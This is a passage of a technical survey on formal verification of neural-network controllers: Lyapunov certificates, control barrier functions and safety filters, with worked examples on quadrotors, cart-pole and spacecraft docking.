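Linear bounds over a large box are usually too loose. In the example, the chord for ReLU(x) is 0.5 above the true value at x = 0, and such gaps add up over several layers. *Branch-and-bound* tightens the bounds by splitting boxes, as dReal does. The verifier discards a box if the lower bound on F is positive there, and otherwise cuts it in two and tries each half. The proof is complete when no boxes are left.

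Even the ranges that failed above are enough if the interval is split at zero. For x between 0 and 1, ReLU(x) lies between 0 and 1 and ReLU(−x) is zero, so the bound is 1.2 − 1 − 0 = 0.2. The half from −1 to 0 gives the same bound. Two boxes with crude bounds are thus enough to prove what took linear bounds on one box. The choice of bounds matters much more in eight dimensions, because tighter bounds on each box save many rounds of splitting.

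Unlike dReal, alpha-beta-CROWN uses linear bounds and runs on graphics processors, where it can bound tens of thousands of boxes at once. It can also use the linear bound a·x + b to choose where to cut a box, by cutting along the variable xᵢ for which |aᵢ| times the box's width along xᵢ is largest. This works better than the simplest rule, cutting the longest side, because it picks the variable that most affects the bound.

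Before attempting a proof, the program searches for a counterexample by *projected gradient descent*. It starts from many states in the box and moves each one in the direction that makes the violation worse, moving it back into the box whenever it leaves. This is fast, and any violation it finds is real, but failing to find one doesn't prove that none exists.

### Restricting the proof to a level set

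For the quadrotor, Yang and colleagues needed both better bounds and a different statement to prove. Earlier work, including that of Chang and colleagues, first proved that V decreases everywhere in a box, then took the largest level set of V that fits inside the box as the certified region.

The box is only a guess about where to look. Its eight dimensions give it 256 corners, which combine extremes such as the largest tilt, the fastest fall and the worst estimate. With limited thrust, the quadrotor may not recover from some of these states, or V may have to rise before it can return. A single such state makes the claim about the whole box false, even if the certified region would never have contained that state. A smaller box avoids the bad corners, but the certified region then has to fit inside it. When Yang and colleagues trained quadrotor controllers under this older condition, gradient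 search kept finding violations, so they never had a candidate worth verifying.

Their replacement fixes a level ρ and a rate κ between 0 and 1, and requires for every state s in the box that

V(s) ≥ ρ, or both V(s⁺) ≤ (1 − κ)V(s) and s⁺ is in the box.

The certified region S is the set of states in the box with V below ρ. For a state in S, the first alternative is false, so the second must hold. This means that s⁺ is in the box and V(s⁺) is below ρ, so s⁺ is also in S. After t steps, V is at most (1 − κ)ᵗ times its starting value, so it shrinks to zero and the state approaches the target, the only point where V is zero. States outside S no longer have to satisfy any condition.

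The condition requires s⁺ to stay in the box because time is discrete. A continuous trajectory has to cross the boundary to leave the box, but a discrete one can jump over it and land where V is low but nobody has checked that V decreases.

The new condition can also certify larger regions. Yang and colleagues give the example of a point in the plane that moves a tenth of the way to the origin at each step, with V = x₁² + x₂² and a square box from −1 to 1 in both variables. Every trajectory that starts in the square stays there and converges to the origin. The older method certifies only the disc inside the square, because that is the largest level set that fits. The new condition, with ρ just above 2, certifies the whole square. The gain is modest here because the disc covers 79% of the square, but in eight dimensions the corresponding ball fills only 1.6% of its box.

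Branch-and-bound handles an "or" well because the verifier can bound both alternatives on each small box and discard the box as soon as one of them holds throughout it. Far from the target, V ≥ ρ usually holds throughout the box, so the box can be discarded without analysing the dynamics. The hard boxes straddle the surface V = ρ. The verifier may have to split these further, separating the two sides of the surface, before either alternative holds throughout a box. To find the largest ρ that works, Yang and colleagues repeat the verification, raising ρ after a success and lowering it after a failure.

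The target is hard for this verifier to handle, as it was for dReal, because V(s⁺) − (1 − κ)V(s) is exactly zero there. Yang and colleagues adjusted the splitting rule so that cuts tend to pass through the target. The tutorial by Li and colleagues uses a tolerance instead. In its example, the verifier proves V(s⁺) < 0.9V(s) + 10⁻⁶, which forces V down to about 10⁻⁵ but not necessarily to zero. The excluded ball in the 2019 proofs has a similar effect.

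Yang and colleagues train the networks on counterexamples found by gradient search, penalise large weights to keep the networks from becoming steep, and run the verifier, alpha-beta-CROWN, only after training. Training the quadrotor's networks this way takes minutes, and the proof takes nearly all of the total time.

### Training on certified bounds

A network can satisfy the Lyapunov condition everywhere and still be very slow to verify, because the verifier relies on bounds that may be loose. In the earlier example, 1.2 − |x| was always positive, but calculating with ranges gave a lower bound of −0.8. Gradient search finds real violations for training to correct, but it doesn't detect loose bounds. *Certified Training with Branch-and-Bound for Lyapunov-stable Neural Control* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2024) introduces a method called CT-BaB, which includes the bounds in the training loss.

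They first turn the condition on each state into a single number,

g(s) = min{ ρ − V(s), max(0, V(s⁺) − (1 − κ)V(s)) + the distance by which s⁺ overshoots the box },

which is at or below zero exactly when the condition holds at s. Linear bound propagation gives an upper bound ḡ(Q) on g over a whole sub-box Q. This bound is built from matrix products and simple functions of the weights, so a program can differentiate it and lower it by gradient descent. The loss for one sub-box is

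max(0, ḡ(Q) + ε) + λ max(0, g(s_Q) + ε),

where s_Q is the worst state that gradient search finds in Q, ε is a small margin and λ a small weight. When the first term reaches zero, the condition is proved on all of Q and not just at sampled states. The program averages the loss over sub-boxes that together cover the full box.

CT-BaB splits the box into smaller sub-boxes as it trains, because a single bound over the full box would be useless and a fine split from the start would waste computation on easy parts. For the lidar quadrotor, it began with 44,032 sub-boxes. After each pass through the data, it halved every sub-box whose bound was still positive, trying a cut along each of the eight variables and keeping the one that gave the lowest loss. It ended with about 20.4 million sub-boxes, 94% of which needed no further cutting.

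If V is large everywhere, V ≥ ρ holds almost everywhere and the certified region, where V < ρ, is almost empty. Shi and colleagues therefore draw random states from the box and add a penalty to the loss when too few of them have V below ρ.

At the end, alpha-beta-CROWN checks the whole box again, starting from the 20.4 million sub-boxes. This remains sound as long as the sub-boxes cover the whole box, because the verifier proves each one afresh. The table compares the results with those of Yang and colleagues. Volumes can be compared only within a row, because different rows use different units.

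| System | State dimension | Method | Training | Verification | Volume of certified region |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum, angle measured | 4 | Yang and colleagues | 7.3 min | 94 s | 6.26 |
| | | CT-BaB | 11.8 min | 5.3 s | 12.23 |
| Quadrotor, full state measured | 6 | Yang and colleagues | 8.1 min | 1.1 h | 3.29 |
| | | CT-BaB | 1.5 h | 49 s | 54.39 |
| Quadrotor, lidar | 8 | Yang and colleagues | 7.5 min | 8.9 h | 6.7 × 10⁻⁹ |
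| | | CT-BaB | 2.0 h | 0.8 h | 1.1 × 10⁻⁶ |

CT-BaB verifies the lidar quadrotor 11 times faster than Yang and colleagues did and certifies a region 164 times larger. The speed depends on passing the sub-boxes to the verifier. Without them, the verifier had not finished after 12 hours, although it was checking a much larger region than Yang and colleagues had certified. CT-BaB also moves work from verification into training. Training and verification together took 2.8 hours for the lidar quadrotor, against 9.0 for Yang and colleagues, but CT-BaB was slightly slower overall for the six-dimensional quadrotor. The comparison is most direct for the lidar quadrotor, because the two papers list identical boxes for it but different ones for the pendulum and the six-dimensional quadrotor.

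A 164-fold increase in volume in eight dimensions corresponds to a region about 1.9 times as wide in each dimension. The box has a volume of about 0.001, so CT-BaB certifies about 0.1% of it, and the earlier controller about 0.0007%. But even the largest ellipsoid that fits inside an eight-dimensional box fills only 1.6% of it. The CT-BaB region has the same volume as an ellipsoid 72% as wide as that one, and the earlier region has the same volume as one 38% as wide. If the certified regions had that shape, the quadrotor could start about 7 centimetres from its target height with CT-BaB, and about 4 with the earlier controller, provided that everything else, including the estimate, was exactly right. Regions of this size are useful for hovering in still air but far too small for recovery from a gust.

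The final check visited 2.7 billion boxes, at close to a million per second. A uniform grid with that many cells would have only 15 along each axis, against 100 in the earlier grid example, so adaptive splitting and better bounds save much work. But the number of boxes still grows exponentially with dimension. A full quadrotor has twelve state dimensions, or 24 with an estimator, and 24 dimensions at 15 cells per axis would take about 10²⁸ boxes.

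### The reach of alpha-beta-CROWN in 2026

The tutorial by Li and colleagues presents the verifier as a general tool for control engineers. It accepts any function built from supported operations, which include arithmetic, powers, exponentials, trigonometric functions, the common activation functions, convolutions and softmax. The networks can therefore be much more varied than those in the quadrotor example.

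The tutorial extends the level-set condition to continuous-time systems and to systems with bounded disturbances. In continuous time, the decrease condition contains the gradient of V, so the verifier adds the gradient computation to the function it bounds. Barrier functions need this too. A second condition ensures that the motion points inwards wherever the certified region touches the side of the box, and the proof leaves out a small level set around the target. Disturbances become inputs alongside the state, so each disturbance variable adds a dimension to the box that the verifier has to split.

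Engineers who already have scripts for dReal can run them on alpha-beta-CROWN by changing one line. Li and colleagues claim that the tool handles many of the same problems at much larger scale, but they report no timed comparison between the two. The tutorial's only speed figure for certified training is again for the planar quadrotor, where the resulting model was about 5 times faster to verify than one trained on counterexamples. This figure is lower than either quadrotor figure from Shi and colleagues, and the tutorial does not specify the setting. Huan Zhang, one of the tool's developers, is an author of the tutorial and of both quadrotor papers, so none of this evidence is independent.

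The verifier accepts only boxes as domains, so an engineer has to rewrite any condition on a ball or a level set as an "or" over a surrounding box. It also has a time limit, 360 seconds by default, and returns "unknown" when time runs out. Like a timeout in dReal, this result neither proves nor refutes the condition.

State dimension remains the main limit. Yang and colleagues call the dimensions of their systems moderate, and Shi and colleagues name low dimension as the main limitation of their work. They suggest that future work on Lyapunov functions could split on the values of neurons inside the network instead of on the state variables. The verifier already supports this, and the "beta" in its name refers to the extra variables it optimises when it splits on neurons. This might help when there are many state variables but only a few neurons whose behaviour is in doubt.

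### Lipschitz networks and Taylor bounds

Another way to get tight bounds is to restrict the network so that its curvature is known in advance. *Learning Robust Control Lyapunov Functions through Lipschitz Neural Networks* (Wei, Krishnamurthy and Khorrami, July 2026) uses networks whose construction keeps their Lipschitz constant at or below a chosen value γ, regardless of training. In one version, each hidden layer multiplies its input by a matrix that never lengthens a vector. The restriction barely limits a Lyapunov function on a bounded region, because V/1000 proves the same thing as V. The controller may need steep responses, so Wei et al. allow it a larger constant.

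They use this construction to derive explicit limits on the second and third derivatives. For the version just described, the curvature of a network with L layers is at most (L − 1)γ^(3/2) times the largest curvature of a single neuron's function. With tanh neurons, three layers and γ = 1, this limit is about 2 × 0.77 = 1.54. They show that the corresponding limit for ordinary networks grows much faster with depth.

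Let Φ be the quantity that has to stay positive, such as −V′ with some margin subtracted. For a box with midpoint m and half-widths v, Wei and colleagues compute three lower bounds and keep the best:

- Φ(m) − K‖v‖, where K limits the slope of Φ;
- Φ(m) − |∇Φ(m)|·v − ½H‖v‖², where H limits its curvature;
- a longer expression with the exact curvature at m and a remainder that shrinks like ‖v‖³.

The first is the steepness argument behind the uniform grid. The second uses the actual slope at the midpoint, so its error comes only from curvature and shrinks with the square of the box's size. Suppose K = H = 10 and the verifier needs upper and lower bounds within 0.01 of each other. Slope alone requires ‖v‖ = 0.001, but with curvature ‖v‖ can be about 0.03. In six dimensions, making boxes 32 times as wide along each axis reduces the worst-case number of boxes by a factor of a billion. The computation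 required still grows exponentially with the dimension, as Wei and colleagues state in their worst-case analysis.

Unlike linear bound propagation, the method requires V to have three continuous derivatives, which excludes ReLU and leaky ReLU neurons. The limits K and H hold for the whole state space, so they can be pessimistic in any one box, whereas alpha-beta-CROWN recomputes its linear bounds for each box. Wei and colleagues answer that the pessimism affects only the remainder terms, which vanish quickly as the boxes shrink.

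"Success" here is a weaker result than an "unsat" from dReal. The algorithm stops successfully once its upper and lower bounds on the minimum of Φ differ by no more than a tolerance δ, even if the lower bound is slightly negative. It then proves only that Φ ≥ −δ. The algorithm can therefore accept a small violation, whereas the tolerance in dReal could only cause false alarms. An engineer can compensate by building a margin larger than δ into Φ, which keeps V′ negative.

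Unlike the quadrotor proofs, the method accounts for disturbances. If an unknown push of size at most ε(x) acts on the system through a matrix G, it can add at most ‖∇V(x)·G‖ε(x) to V′, so Wei and colleagues require V to decrease even with that term added. The system may not converge to the target, because the push never stops, but it does reach a neighbourhood of the target and stay there. However, the controller has to measure the full state, which the lidar quadrotor could not do. They test the method in simulation on six systems, including a planar quadrotor and a SCARA arm, a type of robot used in assembly.

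A disturbance bound can also account for errors in the model. If the engineer knows that the true dynamics differ from the equations by at most ε(x) in every state x, the proof for the disturbed model applies to the real machine. The engineer has to establish that bound separately, and if it holds only with 95% confidence, the guarantee for the real machine has only that confidence too.

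## Neural control barrier functions as safety filters

The proofs for the pendulum and the quadrotor each cover only one controller. To put a safety filter around an arbitrary learned core, an engineer needs a control barrier function (CBF). For a neural CBF, the verifier has to prove that at every state in the safe set, some input within the allowed limits satisfies the CBF inequality. That inequality contains the network's gradient, so the verifier must bound the gradient as well as the network's output.

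### Some permitted input at every state

With a fixed controller, the verifier replaces u by the controller's formula and is left with an inequality in the state alone. A CBF leaves u open, which seems to require a search over inputs at every state. But B′ is linear in u, so if each input u_j has its own limits, from l_j to h_j, one of the two limits is always a best choice. Write w_j(x) for the effect of input j on B′, which is ∇B(x) times the j-th column of g(x). The condition is then

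∇B(x) · f(x) + Σ max(w_j(x) l_j, w_j(x) h_j) + α(B(x)) ≥ 0

for every x with B(x) ≥ 0, and u no longer appears.

Some earlier verifiers chose a particular controller and tried to prove that it satisfies the CBF inequality. Zhang, Vorobeychik and colleagues (2023) point out in *Exact Verification of ReLU Neural Control Barrier Functions* that this can reject a valid B. Suppose the chosen controller for the braking car never brakes harder than a/2. At the boundary of the safe set, B′ is then at most −v/2, so the proof fails, even though full braking would satisfy the inequality.

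Their own method checks only the boundary, where B = 0, which by Nagumo's theorem is enough to show that some controller keeps the system in the set. But this check does not determine which α will work in the filter. Suppose the best input gives B′ = 0 at the boundary but only B′ = −2 at a state further in, where B = 1. With α(B) = B, the inequality at that state becomes −2 + 1 ≥ 0 and fails, while with α(B) = 2B it holds. The engineer must therefore choose a steep enough α for the filter or verify the whole inequality for the α in use.

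### ReLU networks, piece by piece

A ReLU neuron is either on, when it passes its input unchanged, or off, when it outputs zero. Once we fix which neurons are on, the network is a linear function of the state, with a constant gradient. The state space splits into flat-sided pieces, one for each on-off pattern that occurs. At the boundaries between pieces, at least one neuron's input is exactly zero and the gradient jumps.

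The joints take up no volume, so random samples will almost never hit one. They can still ruin the proof, as an example from Zhang and colleagues shows. The system is

x₁′ = x₁ + u and x₂′ = −x₁ + 5x₂,

with no limit on u, and the candidate is B = 1 − |x₁| − |x₂|, which a network with four ReLU neurons can represent exactly. The set where B ≥ 0 is a diamond with corners at distance 1 from the origin. On each side of the diamond the gradient is one of (±1, ±1), so u always affects B′, and because u is unlimited, some value of u makes B′ positive. Every piece passes.

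At the top corner, (0, 1), x₂ rises at a rate of 5 whatever the input is. To keep B from falling, the input has to push the state left at a speed of about 5 or more just to the right of the corner, and push it right just as hard just to the left. No single input does both, and the system leaves the diamond. It also leaves from any point in the diamond with x₂ above 1/5, because x₂′ is positive there and x₂ keeps growing.

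Zhang and colleagues correct the test as follows. At each boundary state there must be an adjoining piece and a permitted input such that

- the motion keeps the state in that piece, meaning that the input to every neuron now at zero moves in the direction the piece requires (not downwards for "on", not upwards for "off"); and
- B does not fall, using that piece's gradient.

At the top corner, staying in the right-hand piece requires u ≥ 0, but keeping B from falling there requires u ≤ −5. For the left-hand piece, the conditions are u ≤ 0 and u ≥ 5. No u satisfies either pair, so the test correctly rejects the diamond. Zhang and colleagues prove that B is valid exactly when every boundary state passes this test and no piece contains an unsafe state with B ≥ 0. Because the test is exact, it adds no slack, unlike a bound. But the dynamics may still be nonlinear on each piece, in which case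 the program has to solve a nonlinear optimisation problem to find the worst state. A solver that stops at a local minimum could miss a violation.

### Finding the boundary pieces

A single layer of 64 neurons can cut a plane into as many as 2,081 pieces and a six-dimensional space into about 83 million, and further layers can divide these again. Only the pieces that the boundary crosses matter for invariance. To find them, Zhang and colleagues cover the state space with boxes, use interval bounds to discard every box in which B cannot be zero, and refine the rest. They then use linear bounds to narrow down which neurons can switch inside each remaining box. Their program lists the remaining activation patterns, checks the piece corresponding to each one, and then checks the places where pieces meet.

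A year later, in a follow-up called *SEEV*, Zhang, Gao and colleagues (2024), including two of the same authors, wrote that this approach was still intractable for high-dimensional systems because it solves a nonlinear problem for every piece. SEEV replaces the search over boxes with a breadth-first search that starts from one boundary piece and works outwards through its neighbours. This search stays on one connected stretch of boundary, so a safe set with a hole in it needs a second starting piece. For each piece, SEEV first tries a linear condition that is quick to check and sufficient for safety, and runs the exact test only if that condition fails.

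SEEV also trains the network to have fewer boundary pieces. The pattern of on and off neurons changes abruptly as the state moves, so gradient descent cannot optimize it directly. SEEV therefore replaces each neuron's "on" or "off" with the smooth value 1/(1 + e^(−kz)), where z is the neuron's input and k sets how sharp the switch is. It then clusters the training states where |B| is small and adds a penalty to the loss for every pair of states in the same cluster whose patterns differ. The clusters are necessary because a boundary made of a single piece would be flat and could not enclose a region.

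The verifier runs in a loop with training and returns any counterexample it finds: an unsafe state with B ≥ 0, a failure inside a piece, or a failure at a joint. In the reported simulations, SEEV made verification significantly more efficient without making the barrier functions worse. *Efficient Verification and Falsification of ReLU Neural Barrier Certificates* (2025) also develops an exact condition for ReLU networks, but for barrier certificates, along with an algorithm that can prove or refute a candidate.

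### Bounds on the gradient of a smooth network

Networks with smooth activations such as tanh are differentiable everywhere, but they have no linear pieces for a verifier to enumerate. Their gradient varies from state to state, so the verifier has to bound it over whole regions.

Linear bound propagation, used for the quadrotor, can be extended from a network's output to its gradient. *Verification of Neural Control Barrier Functions with Symbolic Derivative Bounds Propagation* (Hu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) does this for ReLU networks, where each neuron's derivative is 0 when the neuron is off and 1 when it is on. It combines these gradient bounds with linear bounds on the dynamics. *Simultaneous Synthesis and Verification of Neural Control Barrier Functions* (Wang, Knoedler and colleagues) uses gradient bounds and branch-and-bound inside the training loop, and draws new training data from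 regions where the proof failed.

The method by Vertovec and colleagues handles a wide range of activation functions, including tanh. It appeared in November 2025 and then at the Learning for Dynamics and Control Conference in 2026. For a single region of the state space, it works as follows.

1. Find a range for every neuron's input. On that range, enclose both the neuron's function and its derivative between straight lines. For tanh the derivative is 1 − tanh²(z), a bump of height 1 centred on zero.
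2. Write the gradient of the network as a product of matrices, one per layer. Each matrix is the layer's *Jacobian*, which lists the slope of every output of the layer with respect to every input. It equals the layer's weights, with each row multiplied by the derivative of one neuron.
3. Multiply the matrices together, starting from the last layer. Every entry is a sum of products of two quantities that each have linear bounds. The product rule from the quadrotor proof, called a *McCormick relaxation*, turns each product back into a linear bound.
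4. Replace the dynamics by their tangent at the centre of the region, plus a guaranteed limit on the error (a first-order Taylor bound). For the sine of an angle between 0 and 0.2 radians, the error is at most about 0.001, and halving the region cuts it to a quarter or less.
5. Multiply the gradient by the dynamics with McCormick relaxations again. Then add the contribution of the best input and a lower bound on α(B).

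The result is a linear function of the state that lies below the left side of the CBF inequality throughout the region. If this function is at or above zero at every corner of the region, the inequality holds throughout the region. The verifier can skip this calculation wherever the upper bound on B is negative, because that region lies outside the claimed set. An upper bound on the left side can prove that the inequality fails somewhere, which refutes the candidate. If neither attempt succeeds, the verifier splits the region and tries again.

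McCormick's rule gives two lower bounds for each product, and any weighted average of the two is also a valid lower bound. Vertovec and colleagues weight them equally instead of searching for the best weights, which is simpler but makes the bound somewhat looser.

Suppose an input runs from a negative limit l to a positive limit h, and its effect w lies between w_lo and w_hi in the region. Setting the input to h contributes at least w_lo·h, and setting it to l contributes at least w_hi·l. The paper's formula for the best input in step 5 uses w_lo in both products, which does not give a valid lower bound. If w can be anything from −1 to 1 and the input anything from −½ to ½, the formula gives a contribution of at least ½, even at states where w = 0 and the input has no effect. This is probably a misprint, and checking the published code would show whether it is, but it concerns exactly the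 benchmarks that have inputs.

The regions are *simplices*, which have n + 1 corners in n dimensions, such as triangles in two dimensions and tetrahedra in three. The quadrotor verifier used boxes and cut them along one state variable at a time. Vertovec and colleagues argue that such cuts are less effective because the CBF inequality ties several variables together. They split each simplex along its longest edge, which may run diagonally. The mesh becomes fine only where B or the left side of the inequality is close to zero.

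### The comparison with dReal

Vertovec and colleagues tested the method on six systems, with α(B) = B throughout. Four of them have no control input. Three of these four have two state dimensions:

- the Darboux system, for which earlier work reported no polynomial barrier function of degree below six from convex optimisation;
- a system with exponential and sine terms;
- a system with two obstacles, one of them L-shaped.

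The fourth system is a drone that steers around an obstacle at constant speed, and its state has three dimensions. These four systems are in the first four rows of the table.

| System | State dimension | Neurons per hidden layer | Regions examined | Time | Time with dReal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No control input | 2 or 3 | 64, 64 | 1,432 | 1.66 s | 635 s |
| No control input | 2 or 3 | 64, 64 | 3,554 | 5.83 s | 1,820 s |
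| No control input | 2 or 3 | 64, 64 | 25,446 | 25.4 s | timed out |
| No control input | 2 or 3 | 128, 256, 128 | 9,142 | 145 s | timed out |
| Point steered past a disc | 2 | 64, 64, 8 | 4,608 | 5.86 s | not applicable |
| Cart with a pole | 4 | 64, 64 | 3,026,098 | 2,147 s | not applicable |

The method proved the conditions over the whole state space in all six cases. In the two cases where dReal also finished, the method was about 380 and 310 times faster on the same trained networks. All runs used an ordinary desktop computer with an Intel i7-6700K processor, 16 GB of memory and an NVIDIA GTX 1060 graphics card, hardware that was about ten years old. Part of the speed comes from the graphics card, which processes many simplices at once, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the better bounds, although an engineer who uses the method gets both advantages. The comparison also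 excludes exact verification of ReLU networks, because the tested networks use tanh.

Only the two systems with inputs are relevant to a safety filter. Without an input, the maximum over u disappears, and B is a barrier certificate for an uncontrolled system. The dReal comparison covers only systems without inputs.

The steered point is the easier of the two systems with inputs, but its inputs set the velocity directly, which is unrealistic. In the more realistic cart system, a force of at most 10 newtons has to keep the cart within 2 metres of the centre of its track, from speeds of up to 3 metres per second. The safe set only requires the pole to stay within the box of states under study, and the pole weighs a tenth as much as the cart, so the task is close to the braking car with a wall at each end. Ignoring the pole, the cart can brake at about 9 metres per second squared and stops from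 full speed in half a metre.

The box has edges at a tilt of 30 degrees and a rotation rate of 2 radians per second. The formula that Vertovec and colleagues verify has no condition for states that leave through those edges, although the tutorial by Li and colleagues includes one. Without that condition, and unless B happens to be negative along the edges, the proof shows only that the cart stays on its track as long as its speed and the pole stay within the box.

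### Network size and state dimension

"Scalable" can refer to the size of the network or to the number of state dimensions, and the table shows the two separately.

Network size mainly affects the time needed to verify each region. With two layers of 64 neurons, the verifier spent between 0.7 and 1.6 milliseconds per region. With the 128-256-128 network, which has about 15 times as many weights, it spent about 16 milliseconds, so the time per region grew roughly in proportion to the number of weights. The larger network needed fewer regions than one of the small ones, though on a different system. These results support the scaling that Vertovec and colleagues claim. dReal did not return a result for the large network within its time limit.

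The number of regions grows with state dimension. The two-dimensional steered point needed 4,608 regions, and the four-dimensional cart needed about 3.03 million, or 657 times as many. These are different systems, so the ratio is only a rough guide. If two more dimensions multiplied the count by 657 again, a six-dimensional system would need about two billion regions and 16 days on the same graphics card. A newer card or better splitting would shorten this, but the growth would still be exponential. The results improve how verification scales with network size, but do little to improve how it scales with state dimension.

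Larger networks are still worth using. Vertovec and colleagues report that a large tanh network let them certify a larger set for the Darboux system than Zhang and colleagues' exact method did.

The cart's four dimensions are also roughly within reach of older Hamilton–Jacobi methods. Chen and colleagues put the practical limit of these methods at about four state dimensions, and Wang's 2023 Delft master's thesis, *Synthesis and Verification of Neural Control Barrier Functions for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, puts it at five. The methods compute the largest possible safe set on a grid, with no training and no candidate that might fail verification, so a neural CBF is one option among several for the cart. Wang prefers the neural CBF, arguing that grid solutions suffer from numerical errors and can make the controller jerk, while a CBF gives smooth control.

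In exact verification of ReLU networks, the effects of network size and state dimension are harder to separate, because increasing either one increases the number of linear pieces. SEEV's training penalty reduces the number of boundary pieces, but that number still depends on both.

### An arbitrary controller inside the filter

Once a verifier has proved B valid, the filter works as it did for the car. At each moment it takes the action that the core proposes and solves

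minimise ‖u − u_core‖² over permitted u, subject to ∇B(x) · (f(x) + g(x)u) ≥ −α(B(x)).

*Using Finite-Time Control to Synthesize Dynamic Backup Control Barrier Functions* (2026) states that, for a general CBF under some regularity conditions, the filter's optimisation problem has a solution at every state in the set, and the resulting controller keeps the system in the set forever. The proposed action appears only in the objective, so it can influence which safe action the filter picks but cannot make an unsafe one acceptable.

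Some other approaches to safe reinforcement learning penalize danger in the reward instead of using a filter. Wang notes that these can still lead to unsafe actions early in training. A filter with a valid B is as strict at the start of training as it is later.

The filter makes the smallest change at each moment, but this may not give the smallest total change over a whole journey. If the core drives hard towards an obstacle, the filter may hold the system at the boundary of the safe set, when an earlier and larger correction would have steered it around the obstacle.

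When the barrier function is a ReLU network, it has several candidate gradients at the boundaries between its linear pieces. At such a boundary, Zhang and colleagues solve one quadratic program for each adjoining piece, with an added constraint that the motion stays in that piece, and use the solution closest to the proposed action. Away from the boundaries, this reduces to the usual single quadratic program.

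### When the filter has no solution

The proof guarantees a solution only for states inside the set, with the verified α and no other constraints. These conditions can fail, for example, if a gust pushes the state out of the set or an engineer changes α after verification to make the filter less intrusive.

Combining two barrier functions can also leave the filter with no valid input. One might require braking of at least 4 metres per second squared, to avoid hitting the car in front, and the other at most 3, to avoid being hit from behind. Each requirement can be met alone, so separate proofs for the two functions don't guarantee that any input satisfies both. The 2026 paper on backup barrier functions therefore defines a CBF with several components, for which a single input has to satisfy all the inequalities.

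Solving the quadratic program also raises a purely numerical problem. General-purpose solvers stop when successive answers differ by less than a tolerance. Autenrieb, Spiller and Jha (2026), in *Finite-Step Algorithms for Input-Constrained Control Barrier Function-Based Safety Filters*, point out that this rule does not directly limit the number of steps and does not distinguish a solver that has failed from a problem that has no solution. The distinction matters in flight because a safe action still exists if the solver failed, but no permitted action satisfies the inequality if the problem is infeasible.

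For one constraint and separate limits on each input, we can tell the two apart with simple arithmetic. A solution exists exactly when the sum of maxima from the start of this section is large enough at the current state. Suppose two inputs each run from −1 to 1, the core proposes (0, 0), and the CBF inequality is 3u₁ + u₂ ≥ 3.5. The left side can be as large as 4, so there is a solution. Without the input limits, the smallest change that satisfies the inequality would be (1.05, 0.35). Cutting the first input back to 1 lowers the left side to 3.35, which violates the inequality, so the filter must also raise the second input to 0.5, giving (1, 0.5). If the right side were 4.5, no input within the limits would satisfy the inequality.

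Autenrieb and colleagues give an exact algorithm for this redistribution. With n inputs, it needs at most n passes if the proposed action is within the limits, and a related procedure handles at most 2n events if it is not. An engineer can therefore work out in advance the longest the filter can take.

When no solution exists, the filter must still send the machine a command. A common fallback is the input that makes B′ as large as possible, which for the car is full braking. Outside the set, α(B) is negative, so the CBF inequality requires B to rise, and a system that satisfies it moves back towards the set. Wang counts this tendency to recover among the advantages of CBFs. But the proof of validity covers only states with B ≥ 0, so it does not guarantee that an input satisfying the inequality exists outside the set, and in the braking example the car at 9 metres had none.

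## Spacecraft docking under a reinforcement-learning controller

A safety filter can keep a docking spacecraft from approaching too fast, but it does not ensure that the spacecraft arrives. *Formally Verifying Deep Reinforcement Learning Controllers with Lyapunov Barrier Certificates* (Mandal, Amir and colleagues, 2024) proves both properties before flight for controllers first trained by reinforcement learning, in which a program improves a controller by trial and error in simulation. Henzinger and colleagues studied a similar manoeuvre with more state dimensions. Their method checks the barrier function during flight, and only near the spacecraft's current state.

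### The docking task

In the task of Mandal and colleagues, a 12-kilogram spacecraft, the *deputy*, flies towards another, the *chief*, in a plane. The state x has four dimensions: the deputy's position (p, q) relative to the chief, in metres, and its velocity (p′, q′). Thrusters push with up to 1 newton along each axis. Both craft orbit the Earth, which gives the dynamics

p″ = 2nq′ + 3n²p + F_p/12 and q″ = −2np′ + F_q/12,

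where F_p and F_q are the thrusts and n = 0.001027 radians per second is the rate at which the chief circles the Earth (one orbit takes 102 minutes). These equations are linear.

The deputy's speed limit at a distance r from the chief is 0.2 + 2nr metres per second, or about 0.22 at 10 metres. From rest, one thruster at full power would break this limit in under three seconds. The deputy docks when it reaches a circle 1 metre across, centred on the chief. For the proof, Mandal and colleagues replaced this circle with a square with sides of 0.7 metres, which fits inside it and can be described by linear inequalities. They also replaced the speed limit with a linear approximation.

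Reinforcement learning alone produced controllers that docked well but often flew too fast. Each network was tested in 4,000 simulated flights. Those with two layers of 8, 16 or 32 neurons docked every time but stayed safe in only 11%, 30% and 5% of flights, respectively. The network with two layers of 64 neurons docked and stayed safe in every flight, but the one with two layers of 200 stayed safe in only 92%.

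A direct proof would have to cover each flight from start to finish. Every network took at least 50 steps on average to dock, so the verifier would have to analyse 50 or more copies of the controller chained together. With a certificate, the verifier only has to prove a statement about a single step.

### The reach-while-avoid conditions

The certificate combines a Lyapunov function, for arrival, with a barrier function, for safety. Write x⁺ for the state one step after x under the controller. A function V is a *reach-while-avoid certificate* if there are constants β < α and ε > 0 such that

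- V(x) ≤ β at every starting state;
- V(x) ≥ α at every unsafe state;
- V(x⁺) ≤ V(x) − ε at every state outside the goal where V(x) ≤ β.

Suppose the deputy is at a state with V ≤ β and has not reached the goal. V is lower at the next state, so the next state cannot be unsafe, and the same argument applies to every later step until the deputy reaches the goal. V cannot keep falling by ε forever, because a network has a lowest value on a bounded region, so the deputy must eventually reach the goal. The function β − V serves as the barrier function B.

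The conditions do not rule out a crash after arrival, and neither does plain "reach while avoid" in Fossil 2.0. This hardly matters for docking, because the manoeuvre ends on arrival.

The certificates also give no useful deadline for docking. Mandal and colleagues set β = 1 and ε = 10⁻⁷. If V never went below −10, the proof would allow up to 110 million steps, whereas most of the controllers in the simulations docked in 50 to 60. At one step per second, the rate *Scalable Incremental Robustness Analysis of Neural Network Feedback Systems* (2026) uses for a docking model with the same mass and orbit, 110 million steps would take about three and a half years.

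The controller has two layers of 20 ReLU neurons, and the certificate has two layers of 30. With linear dynamics, V(x⁺) is then a piecewise linear function of x. Given enough time, the verifier, Marabou, can decide questions about such functions exactly, without a tolerance like dReal's. It works out which combinations of on and off neurons are possible and solves a linear problem for each. But the number of combinations can grow exponentially with the number of neurons, and a question about one step includes the controller once and the certificate twice, for a total of 160 hidden neurons.

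Marabou is the verifier in a learner-verifier loop that retrains both networks on states near each counterexample for up to 12 hours. The proof therefore covers only the retrained controller, not the one that reinforcement learning originally produced.

### Filtering

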